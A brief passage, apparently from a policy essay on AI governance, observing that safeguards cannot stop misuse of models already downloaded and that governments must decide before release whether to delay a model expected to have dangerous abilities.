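None of these measures would stop someone from misusing a model they have already downloaded. A government that expects a model to have a seriously dangerous ability still has to decide, before release, whether to delay it.
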